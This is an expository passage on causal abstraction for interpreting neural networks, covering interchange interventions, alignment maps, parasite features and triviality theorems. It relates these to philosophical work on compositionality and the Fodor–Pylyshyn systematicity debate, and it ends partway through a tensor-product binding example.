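The algorithm takes four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. It sets B1 to 1 if A1 = A2 and to 0 otherwise, and does the same for B2 with A3 and A4. The output C is 1 if B1 = B2 and 0 otherwise.

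The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Writing ReLU for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the first hidden layer computes

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1);
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

The second hidden layer computes

- u1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and u2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2);
- u3 = h1 + h2 and u4 = h3 + h4.

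The output is

y = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 0.99 u3 − 0.99 u4).

An output of 0 means that the two relations match, and a positive output means that they differ. The network must subtract the 0.99 terms, as it does in the original version of the example in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023). If it added them, the input (1,0,1,0) would give 1.98, but the correct output is 0 because both pairs are mismatched and the relations therefore match.

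These two terms are necessary only when the objects have codes other than 0 and 1. For (3,0,1,0), for example, u1 + u2 is 2 even though both pairs are mismatched. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes the sum negative, so the network correctly outputs 0.

To translate the network into the algorithm, τ sets B1 to 1 if h1 = h2 and B2 to 1 if h3 = h4. It ignores the second hidden layer and maps y = 0 to C = 1.

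An interchange intervention copies part of the activation from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. Suppose the base is (1,0,0,0), the source is (0,0,1,0), and we copy h3 and h4, which carry the information about the second pair.

| Run | h1 to h4 | u1 to u4 | y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0,0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | differ |
| (0,0,1,0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | differ |
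| (1,0,1,0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | match |
| (1,0,0,0) with h3 and h4 from (0,0,1,0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | match |

In the algorithm, the base gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, so C = 0. The source gives B2 = 0. Putting this value into the base run makes B1 and B2 equal, so C becomes 1. The network's output changes in the same way, from 0.01 to 0.

The source (0,0,0,1) would have supplied h3 = 0 and h4 = 1 instead of h3 = 1 and h4 = 0. Both settings translate as "different", and the network gives the same output with either, so they pass the substitution test.

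Taking values from real runs is important because the algorithm and the network can disagree on other values. On real inputs, h3 and h4 are never both positive. Suppose an experimenter sets both to 1 in the run on (1,0,0,0). Because they are equal, the rule for B2 translates them as "same", and the algorithm gives C = 0. But the network outputs 0, which translates as C = 1. Geiger and colleagues avoid such cases by letting τ be partial, so that it need not translate combinations that no input produces. Similarly, a rule in a grammar can be undefined for two verb phrases.

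In the original version of the example, each object is one of three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs. These inputs form 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with a separate source for each of B1 and B2. The code that accompanies *Causal Abstraction* confirms that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

### Why trained networks need a rotation

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues chose the weights in this example by hand so that separate neurons handled separate pairs. Training rarely produces such an arrangement because it tends to spread each piece of information over many neurons. When researchers trained a network on the same-or-different task, they couldn't find the algorithm by assigning groups of neurons to B1 and B2. They found it after rotating the activations of a hidden layer, which means describing the same points with a different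 set of axes.

A small model from *Causal Abstraction* makes the problem concrete. It computes whether two inputs, X1 and X2, are both 1, but its two hidden neurons hold the inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

- Y1 = 0.94 X1 + 0.34 X2;
- Y2 = −0.34 X1 + 0.94 X2.

The output step undoes the tilt, adds the two recovered inputs and returns 1 if the sum is 2. With (0,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source, transferring only X1 should give (1,1) and an output of 1. If we transfer the neuron Y1, the recovered inputs add up to about 1.77, so the output is 0. If we undo the tilt, transfer the first coordinate and tilt the result back, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. So the model holds X1 as a separate quantity, but not in a single neuron.

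Distributed alignment search is a method for finding such axes in a trained network. According to Bau Lab's *Distributed Alignment Search*, it assumes that each variable of the algorithm occupies its own linear subspace of the activations, at right angles to the others. The researcher chooses a layer, a variable and the number k of coordinates it may occupy. The search then learns a rotation R by repeating these steps:

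1. Run the network on a base and a source, and apply R to both activations.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Undo the rotation and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and adjust R to reduce the difference.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Afterwards the researcher tests R on pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

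### Scoring the match

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the score is the network's ordinary accuracy on the task. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this score to measure faithfulness.

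The tilted model has 16 pairs of a base and a source. Transferring along the correct axis gives the right output for all 16. Transferring the neuron Y1, which tests a wrong hypothesis about where X1 is, gives the right output for 13, a score of 81%. A model that always returned 0 would score 75%, because the correct output is 0 for 12 of the 16 pairs, so a score means little unless it is compared with a baseline like this one.

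The result of the test also depends on which inputs the researcher samples. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) point out that exact abstractions are rare in practice, and that a translation learned under one set of conditions may fail under another. For causal models in general, they propose choosing the translation that minimises the worst error over a range of similar conditions.

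A score just below 100% leaves a choice between two descriptions. Suppose a network handles the same-or-different task perfectly except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network exactly, so by the strict definition the network implements that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the algorithm without the exception may still be the better explanation. It is simpler, and it lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair, which we couldn't say if the exception were part of the algorithm. The "leap" language raises the same issue, since we could describe "leap twice" as a mistake in a compositional language or as a correct expression of a noncompositional one.

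The score also depends on which translations the researcher allows. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which D1 records whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2, so D1 has no effect on the output. Yet an invertible translation turns this circuit into the same-or-different algorithm, with B1 equal to D1 and B2 equal to 1 whenever D1 = D2. To set B1 to 1, the experimenter has to fix D1 at 1 and replace the function that computes D2 with one that compares only the third and fourth inputs. Needing this much rebuilding makes it doubtful that the circuit implements the algorithm.

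Denis Sutter and co-authors proved in 2025 that the test excludes almost nothing if any invertible map is allowed. Many researchers therefore use only rotations, which are far more restrictive, or other linear maps.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also make a network appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't use. They begin with a rule that no competent language model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They then imagine a copy of an ordinary language model with one extra neuron, which is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the verb, and the copy behaves exactly like the original.

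An alignment map can nevertheless connect the two. Suppose the model chooses a plural verb when an activation's coordinate along some "number" direction is above 0, and singular subjects have a coordinate of −0.5. With gender first and number second, let the activations for "man" and "woman" be (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Suppose also that the map uses the direction halfway between the two axes. Transferring the value along this direction from "woman" to "man" adds 1 to both coordinates and gives (0, 0.5). The number coordinate is now positive, so the model writes "are", even though both subjects are singular and differ only in gender.

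Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates inputs into two groups, with a steering direction, which controls some aspect of the output, but the network does not use the first to control the second. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in which the discriminative direction has no effect on the output and the steering direction is inactive on ordinary inputs. With a parasite feature, by contrast, the network may use both directions for other purposes, so an altered activation can resemble one the network produces normally.

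A rotation can't amplify the difference it transfers. If singular subjects lay at −3 in the example, the swap would move the activation only to −2 and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map can read from one direction and write to another with any strength. When the discriminative direction d and the steering direction s are at right angles, the map that Sutter and colleagues construct has the effect

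new activation = base + (source − base, measured along d) × (d + λs),

where λ sets the strength. With λ = 2, the gender difference of 2 moves the number coordinate from −3 to 1, and the verb becomes plural.

The value of λ has to meet two demands. A swap between groups must always push the activation past the steering threshold, and a swap within a group must never do so. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable λ exists when

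(ε_max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc) < ε_gap / ε_spread.

On the left, ε_max is the greatest distance of any activation from zero along s, δ_steer is the distance from zero at which the output is sure to change, and 2δ_disc is the minimum distance between the groups along d. On the right, ε_gap is the smallest distance from any activation to a steering threshold, and ε_spread is the width of the wider group along d. The condition is easiest to meet when the groups are compact and far apart. A similar theorem holds for rotations, but the groups must be further apart to make up for the lack of amplification.

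An exact abstraction must also match the network on ordinary inputs, because a swap between two copies of the same sentence changes nothing. A competent model writes "the woman is", contrary to the gender rule, so the rule can't be an exact abstraction of the model. For this rule, the experiments measured how far the swaps shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs.

### Parasite features in trained models

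The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each rotates the activation and then applies an invertible linear transformation to the first two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, a small language model, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number more strongly than rotations did. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps with the more flexible map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 in the best layer, compared with about 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the two did about equally well. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether rotations also find parasite features there.

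In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to classify sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. A learned map made the verdict depend on whether the noun was about entertainment or food. On nouns and adjectives that the search had not used, swapping between the two categories made the intended verdict 37 times more probable relative to the other.

The experiment on addition concerns an algorithm that researchers had taken seriously, unlike these rules, which nobody would propose as explanations. Aaron Mueller and colleagues included it in a 2025 benchmark of interpretability methods. The algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately and uses a "carry-one" variable to record whether the ones digits add up to more than 9. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64, which equals 91, and 0 for 18 + 11. Transferring the carry from the second problem to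 the first should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81.

Llama 3.1 8B solves 99.1% of two-digit additions, but rotations had failed to locate the carry in it. The more flexible maps succeeded, though Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that these maps found a carry variable that rotations miss.

The researchers moved the activation to many points in the plane that the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, by contrast, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively.

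They also removed the plane from the activations altogether. Accuracy on addition fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. Accuracy would probably have fallen further if the model relied on this plane for carrying, though language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Finally, they trained maps to make the carry change the answer by a number other than 10. With 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. For every number from 1 to 9, at least 96.6% of the swaps had the intended effect. No sensible method of addition needs such variables, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model has a carry variable of the proposed kind.

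The evidence is less direct than in the gender experiment. Gender and verb number are unrelated in English, but carrying and adding ten belong to the same calculation, and Sutter and colleagues define only informally what it means for the network not to connect two directions. The case for a parasite feature therefore depends on these three observations. They show that this map is poor evidence for a carry variable, but Llama may still represent the carry in a nonlinear form that the map cannot capture.

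## Why the existence of a homomorphism proves too little

An alignment map only slightly more flexible than a rotation can make a network appear to follow a rule that it doesn't use. Semanticists met a similar problem in the 1990s, when Zadrozny proved that any language can be made compositional if its meanings can be chosen freely. The "leap" language failed Montague's condition only because its meanings had to be sequences of actions.

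### Meanings as tables of uses

Zadrozny starts with any set S of expressions, which combine by concatenation (written as a dot), and any function m that gives each expression a meaning. He proves that there is a second function μ such that, for all s and t,

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

The first equation is Montague's condition, where the operation G applies the new meaning of s, which is a function, to the new meaning of t. The second equation lets us recover the original meaning of s from the new one. So μ keeps all the information in m, and μ is compositional even if m is not.

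In the proof, μ(s) is a table. One row pairs s itself with m(s). Every other row pairs μ(t), for some expression t that can follow s, with μ(s.t):

μ(s) = {⟨s, m(s)⟩} ∪ {⟨μ(t), μ(s.t)⟩ : t in S}.

A table that pairs each argument with one value is a function. Looking up μ(t) in μ(s) gives μ(s.t), and looking up s in μ(s) gives m(s), so both equations hold.

One of Zadrozny's examples is the idiom "high seas", which means the open sea and not seas that are tall. His language has five expressions: "high", "wall", "seas", "high wall" and "high seas". The new meaning of "high" is this table:

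| Look up | Result |
|---|---|
| "high" | m(high) |
| μ(wall) | μ(high wall) |
| μ(seas) | μ(high seas) |

The table μ(high wall) has a single row, which returns the meaning "high wall", and the single row of μ(high seas) returns "open sea". The idiom now satisfies the equation as well as the ordinary phrase. But the new meaning of "high" is little more than a list of the phrases containing it. To add "building" to the language, someone would already have to know what "high building" means and write a row for it.

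The construction also repairs the "leap" language. Each word's table has a row for the word itself, so the tables for "jump" and "leap" differ even though both return JUMP. No two expressions share a table, so the substitution test has no synonyms to exchange and can't fail.

If any expression can follow any other, some tables contain themselves, because μ(s) must have a row for s.s in which μ(s) is the argument. Standard set theory forbids this, so Zadrozny works in a variant that allows it and is consistent if the standard theory is. A theorem of this variant, the solution lemma, guarantees that a system of equations like the one for μ has exactly one solution. The "high seas" tables don't need the lemma, since none of them contains itself.

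Requiring μ to be computable would not exclude such tables, because if one program can list the expressions and another can compute m, a third can produce the rows. Requiring the computation to be quick would not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Crypto-English, which is English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar was murdered on the ides of March" have exchanged meanings, along with all their synonyms. If English is compositional, so is Crypto-English, and its meanings are about as easy to compute.

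The encyclopedia also questions whether the tables are meanings. Someone who didn't know m could match each expression with its table without understanding any of the language.

### Changing the grammar instead

Janssen had proved a companion result in 1983, which keeps the meanings fixed and changes the syntax. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, we can make any assignment of meanings compositional by replacing the syntactic operations, provided that a program can list the expressions. The separate rule for "leap twice" is a simple example.

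The encyclopedia's answer to Janssen's result is that a semantic theory of a human language has to respect what syntacticians have found out about sentence structure. Explanations of networks are less constrained, because the researcher usually chooses both how to decompose the network and how to describe the parts.

### Numerals and the choice of operations

Compositionality becomes a real constraint again if the meanings are fixed and the operations have to come from a limited stock. Zadrozny shows this with two grammars for ordinary numerals. One grammar adds digits on the right, so that "347" is "34" followed by "7". If N is the value of the number so far and D is the value of the new digit, the value of the whole is

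10·N + D.

The other grammar adds digits on the left, so that "347" is "3" followed by "47". The value is now

D·10^k + N,

where k is the number of digits in N. The formula needs k as well as the two values, and Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in D and N alone gives the right results.

No polynomial can compute the value of "1" followed by a numeral from that numeral's value, N. For every two-digit N from 10 to 99, the polynomial would have to return 100 + N. If its degree is below 90, it must then equal 100 + N everywhere, because two polynomials of degree below 90 that agree at 90 points are identical. It would therefore return 107 instead of 17 for "1" followed by "7". A polynomial of higher degree fails in the same way on longer numerals, which supply more points.

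Zadrozny's grammar also allows leading zeros, which cause a worse failure than the one in his theorem. "7" and "07" both have the value 7, but putting "1" in front of them gives 17 and 107. This is the "leap" problem again, and no operation, polynomial or otherwise, can solve it. If the only digits are 1 to 9, the value of N determines its length, so a suitable operation exists and only the restriction to polynomials excludes it.

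Restricting the operations to polynomials still allows some odd results. The formula 10·N + D gives the left-adding grammar a compositional semantics in which numerals read backwards, so "347" means 743. A polynomial of sufficiently high degree can also match any finite list of values, so no finite sample of numerals could refute the claim that some polynomial works. Zadrozny therefore suggests allowing only polynomials of degree 1. Three well-chosen values are then enough to show whether one works for either grammar. But which languages count as compositional now depends on which operations are permitted, and that choice needs its own justification.

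### Any algorithm on any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a similar theorem about causal abstraction, the matching of interventions on a network with interventions on an algorithm. Suppose that the alignment map may be any invertible function on each layer, and that experimenters swap in only values that the network or the algorithm can itself produce. Then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

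- **Countable inputs:** one could number all the possible inputs. This holds for texts and for digital images.
- **No lost information:** every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- **Reachable outputs:** at every layer, each possible output has some activation from which the network would produce it.
- **Enough room:** the network can hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, one neuron each, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
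- **Correct answers:** the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly lose no information, if one ignores rounding. They concede that some outputs may be unreachable in theory, but cite evidence that this is rare in practice. The theorem also requires that the network already perform the task, so it doesn't imply that a network has skills it lacks. It does imply that we cannot use intervention tests to determine which of the possible algorithms a working network uses.

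The proof builds the alignment map layer by layer, roughly as follows:

1. Give every activation that can occur a code, which is a list of numbers. Choose the codes so that each number in the list is enough to identify the whole activation. This is possible because there are only countably many activations to tell apart, and uncountably many real numbers.
2. Reserve one position in the code for each variable of the algorithm. The number in that position identifies the activation, and thereby the input, so the variable's value can simply be looked up.
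3. Replace that number with the one from another input. The numbers in the resulting code now point to different activations, so the code belongs to no activation that occurs naturally. The map is free to translate it back into any unused activation, and the proof picks one from which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that, under a naive definition of "implementing a computation", almost any physical object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that each component of the computation must correspond to a component of the object, with matching causal relations. Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger argument of the same type, because it applies even when the definition includes requirements like Chalmers's.

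In a footnote, Geiger and colleagues also note that the theorem resembles triviality arguments about compositionality by Janssen and the logician Johan van Benthem. They don't pursue the resemblance, but the theorem's proof works much like Zadrozny's. Both proofs begin by giving every item a unique code. Zadrozny uses a table with a row for the expression itself, and Sutter and colleagues use a number that identifies the whole activation. Both proofs then define the results of combining codes case by case, copying them from the meaning function or algorithm to be recovered. In both cases, the map therefore carries the information that the parts were supposed to carry. The table for "high" already contains the meaning of "high seas", and the alignment map already contains the algorithm's answer to every swap.

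The proofs differ in how they deal with the substitution test. Zadrozny's tables leave no synonyms to exchange. The other proof has plenty, since many codes stand for the same value of a variable, but exchanging them never changes the output because the map sends all the resulting mixtures to activations with the same answer. This proof also requires the network to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output, whereas Zadrozny's construction places no conditions on the language.

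### Maps that fit untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues searched for such maps. For the flexible maps they used reversible neural networks, which are invertible by design, and they compared these with linear maps, specifically rotations and reflections.

One series of experiments used the same-or-different task and networks with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the variables for the two pairs were easy to find in the early layers and much harder in the third, a pattern that earlier researchers had taken as a clue to where the network computes them. With the flexible maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps even reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

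The other main series used the Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to continue texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the flexible maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size.

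These untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them and the match can't be exact. Still, the result shows that a perfect score on ordinary test pairs is possible even when the model has no relevant ability.

A flexible map with eight layers fitted the largest model almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to master the task around step 3,000. Simpler maps with one or two layers fitted it that well only later in training, and linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

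Sutter and colleagues did not always find a map that worked. For the same-or-different task, they also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, but no map scored much above the chance level of 50%. The flexible map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity to represent the function that the proof describes.

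### Keeping synonyms together

The philosophers Ali Kazmi and Francis Jeffry Pelletier, and separately Dag Westerståhl, objected to Zadrozny's theorem in 1998. Lappin and Zadrozny present and reply to these objections in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*.

Kazmi and Pelletier argue that μ replaces the meanings with something else, and that one might as well let every expression mean itself. That assignment is also compositional, and the original meanings are just as easy to recover from it, but nobody would call it a semantics. Lappin and Zadrozny answer that semanticists often replace simple meanings with functions. Montague, for instance, treated the meaning of a name as a set of sets instead of a person. They add that letting expressions mean themselves gives all synonyms different meanings, which μ need not do.

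Westerståhl objects that expressions with the same original meaning can receive different tables. In response, Lappin and Zadrozny distinguish two senses of "synonym". In the everyday sense, "jump" and "leap" are synonyms because m gives both the meaning JUMP. In a stricter sense, two expressions are synonyms only if exchanging them never changes the meaning of any larger expression. Lappin and Zadrozny prove that a variant of μ gives strict synonyms the same table. The variant replaces the row for s itself with a row for an end-of-expression mark. This mark is the same for every expression, so strict synonyms no longer differ in that row.

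The requirement to preserve strict synonyms can always be met, so it excludes nothing. Because "jump twice" and "leap twice" differ in meaning, "jump" and "leap" are not strict synonyms, and the variant can give them different meanings. Requiring everyday synonyms to be preserved does exclude something, because if "jump" and "leap" must share a meaning, no μ can make the language compositional. Lappin and Zadrozny accept this but regard the requirement as an addition to compositionality, not part of it.

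They are right about the definition, but the addition seems reasonable for human languages, because speakers can often tell whether two words mean the same thing before anyone has proposed a semantics. Researchers have no such judgements about activations. Sutter and colleagues' theorem would also still hold if maps were required to pass the substitution test, because the map in their proof already passes it.

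### Allowing only linear maps

For networks, the usual remedy is to allow only linear alignment maps, much as Zadrozny allowed only polynomials. The best evidence for it comes from networks whose algorithm the experimenters chose. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three comparisons, a, b and c, each true if two objects are equal. The network must compute whether "(a and b) or (b and c)" is true. The formula "b and (a or c)" always gives the same answer but has different intermediate steps. They trained some networks to store the first formula's intermediate results in the second layer, and others to store the second formula's intermediate results there.

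| Network trained to use | Linear map, correct formula | Linear map, rival formula | Flexible map, rival formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | near 100% | about 75% | near 100% |
| b and (a or c) | near 100% | about 65% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, and flexible maps could not tell the two apart.

There is also reason to expect linear storage, because if a linear map can extract a piece of information, later layers can probably extract it easily too. But networks don't always store information this way. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained by Róbert Csordás and others to repeat sequences of symbols, that record a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the direction. A linear search would miss such a variable. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model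 stores non-linearly, though researchers who look mainly with linear tools are less likely to find one.

The restriction therefore assumes part of what a researcher wants to discover. It is also too loose, as parasite features show. In Sutter and colleagues' language-model experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps had learned some of the task.

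### Preferring short descriptions

A table of uses could also be excluded because it is long. In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny redefines a compositional semantics as one that satisfies the usual equation, has the shortest possible description and covers as many expressions as it can. He prefers this to a rule about polynomials because it doesn't depend on which operations someone approves of.

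His example has 10 verbs and 100 nouns, which form 1,000 verb–noun sentences. Each sentence means an action on an object, except "kick bucket", which means to die. Listing every sentence with its meaning takes 18,000 symbols. A simple procedure then merges words that behave alike into classes, as long as each merger shortens the description. The final description has four rules and takes fewer than 300 symbols. One rule covers the nine ordinary verbs with the 99 ordinary nouns, another covers "kick bucket" alone, and the other two cover "kick" with other nouns and other verbs with "bucket". The procedure separates the idiom from the regular sentences without anyone labelling it beforehand.

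Zadrozny also claims that his definition identifies "kick", and not "bucket", as the idiomatic word. His figures don't support this. A grammar that singles out "bucket" is as short as the one that singles out "kick", and its general rule covers 990 sentences instead of 900. A shorter grammar gives "kick bucket" both its idiomatic and its literal reading, so the shortest description may also be slightly wrong. These are defects of one example, but they show that a lot can depend on small details of the counting.

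Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, apply the same idea to activations. They object that under the usual definition "any function qualifies", including one that assigns meanings arbitrarily. Their alternative is a score based on Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Let Z be a network's activations for a large set of inputs. Let W describe each of these inputs as a sequence of symbols, and let f be the function that turns the descriptions into activations. The score is

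C(Z) = K(Z) / (K(f) + K(Z | W, f)).

The last term is the number of bits needed to correct f's errors. The score has two versions. If the researcher has a particular language in mind, W consists of its sentences. Otherwise W and f are whatever compresses the activations best, so the calculation itself determines the network's own "language".

The score is high when the activations contain a lot of information and a short f can rebuild them from the symbols. Suppose the activations take 1,000 bits to describe. If f and the corrections take 100 bits given the sentences, the score is 10. If f is a table that lists the activation for each sentence, it takes nearly 1,000 bits and the score is close to 1. The table is still a function from sentences to activations, but it no longer makes the network look compositional. Compositionality also becomes a matter of degree, which suits a language that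 is mostly regular but has some idioms.

The drawback is that nobody can calculate the score exactly. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and finding the best W and f would mean searching an exponentially large space. Elmoznino and colleagues estimate the score with standard deep-learning tools, and Zadrozny's merging procedure likewise offers no guarantee of finding the shortest grammar. A low score may therefore mean only that the search missed a good description. The lengths also depend on the programming language. They differ by at most a fixed constant, but that constant can matter when the objects are small. Gauderis and colleagues face a further difficulty in using description length to compare explanations, because part of their total depends on what the reader already knows.

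The size of an alignment map is clearly informative. In the Pythia experiments, the largest maps were equally accurate before and after training, but the size of the map needed for a near-perfect score fell as the model learned. However, we lack a principled way to weigh accuracy against size. Sutter and colleagues recall that researchers had the same dispute about probes, which are small models trained to read information out of activations, and never settled it.

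### Testing on new inputs

A table of how phrases are used is no help with a phrase that isn't in it. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof has the same weakness, since it requires complete knowledge of the network's activations and of the algorithm's answers. They describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the known examples so closely that the result fails on others. The obvious remedy is to judge a map only on inputs that weren't used to construct it.

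Geiger and colleagues defend a version of this. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if only a very complicated map connects the two, because an experimenter could in principle still use such a map to control the network. But they deny that every implementation explains something. We usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in situations we haven't observed. Suppose a child succeeds at the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and we explain this with the algorithm that has a variable for each pair. We should then expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. If the child fails, the variable we found did not represent sameness in general.

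They cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate causal variables that helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task. In one task, the model has to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the alterations include changing the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The models tended to answer correctly when they matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

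A test like this excludes more when its inputs are less like the maps' training data. The flexible maps that scored 100% on untrained Pythia models were tested on new sentences, but the names in those sentences had appeared in the maps' training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the maps on different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. Changing the names therefore distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that had not, which the original test had failed to do.

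In the experiment with the three comparisons, the researchers also tested the maps on fresh inputs, and the flexible maps still fitted the wrong formula almost perfectly. Fresh inputs can expose a map that has memorised its examples, but they are less useful against a map that has learned to compute the algorithm's answers itself, because such a map can give the right answers even for a network that works differently.

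## The systematicity debate and how vectors can hold structure

Intervention tests look for a proposed algorithm in a network. An older debate is about whether networks can have the right kind of structure at all. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the structure of human thought rules out neural networks as a theory of the mind. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied with a method for storing the structure of a sentence in a list of numbers, and researchers now look for such encodings in trained networks.

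### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare "Classical" theories, which treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols, with "Connectionist" theories, which treat it as activity spreading through a network. Both assume that the mind contains representations, which are internal states that stand for things in the world, but they differ on how these representations relate to each other.

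A Classical system meets two conditions. First, its complex representations contain simpler ones as parts, called constituents, and the content of the whole depends on the content of the constituents and their arrangement. Second, its processes respond to this structure. For example, a single rule can take any representation of the form "P and Q" and return P, however complicated P is. Fodor and Pylyshyn mean both conditions literally. When a Classical machine writes "A and B" on its tape, it also writes "A", and the physical parts of the inscription cause what the machine does next.

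Their example network has a node labelled "A and B" connected to a node labelled "A". Activity in the first node excites the second, so the network draws the same inference from "A and B" to "A". But the "A and B" node doesn't contain the "A" node. Only its label has parts, and the network would run the same way with any other labels. Spreading the representation over many neurons makes no difference, because the individual neurons still wouldn't be meaningful parts.

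The argument against networks then runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This fact needs explaining, because a mind could conceivably lack this ability. Someone who learns a language from a phrase book can know one of these sentences without knowing the other.
3. The best explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts, that the same rules combine them, and that each part means about the same in both.
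4. A network without constituents offers no such explanation. It can have a node for one thought and none for the other.
5. Mental representations therefore have constituents, and the mind is not a network of this kind.

A network could still run a Classical system, as the circuits of an ordinary computer do. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept this, but they say the network would then describe only how the brain implements thinking, and the theory of thinking itself would remain Classical. This leaves connectionists with a dilemma. They can't explain systematicity with networks that lack constituents, and networks that have constituents merely implement a symbol system.

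The same argument applies to reasoning. A network could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or it could draw the inference only from premises it acquired on a particular day of the week. Human minds don't seem to have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn rely less on productivity than on systematicity, because their opponents could deny that anyone's capacity for new sentences is unlimited.

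They anticipate the reply that one could build networks that always have both nodes. They answer that a theory must specify a mechanism that ensures this, not just stipulate it. But symbol systems have a similar problem. A grammar could allow "John" only as a subject and "the girl" only as an object, and a machine that used it would have constituents without being systematic. Constituents make systematicity easy to achieve, but the rules also have to treat "John" and "the girl" alike.

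Systematicity also depends on which parts a representation has. A network might represent "John loves the girl" by activating three features: "John as lover", "loves" and "the girl as loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that "John as lover" is then no more related to "John as loved" than to "has a handle". Systematicity requires a representation of John that stays the same whether he is the lover or the loved, and something separate that marks his role. When they wrote, they knew of no serious proposal for giving networks constituents like these.

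### Binding words to roles

Smolensky (1990) made such a proposal in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, which he began as a response to their attack. He describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. A sentence about eating has the roles of eater and eaten, and its nouns fill them. Each filler and each role has its own vector, or list of numbers. The tensor product, written ⊗, binds a filler to a role by multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of products. The sum of the grids for all the bindings represents the whole structure.

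Two-dimensional vectors are enough for "the octopus ate the fish" and "the fish ate the octopus", the example that Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, use to illustrate systematicity. Let the fillers be

- octopus = (1, 2);
- fish = (3, 1);

and the roles

- eater = (1, 1);
- eaten = (1, −1).

Adding the two noun vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences and lose the difference between them, which binding preserves. In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of a grid.

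| Step | "The octopus ate the fish" | "The fish ate the octopus" |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the eater | [1 1; 2 2] | [3 3; 1 1] |
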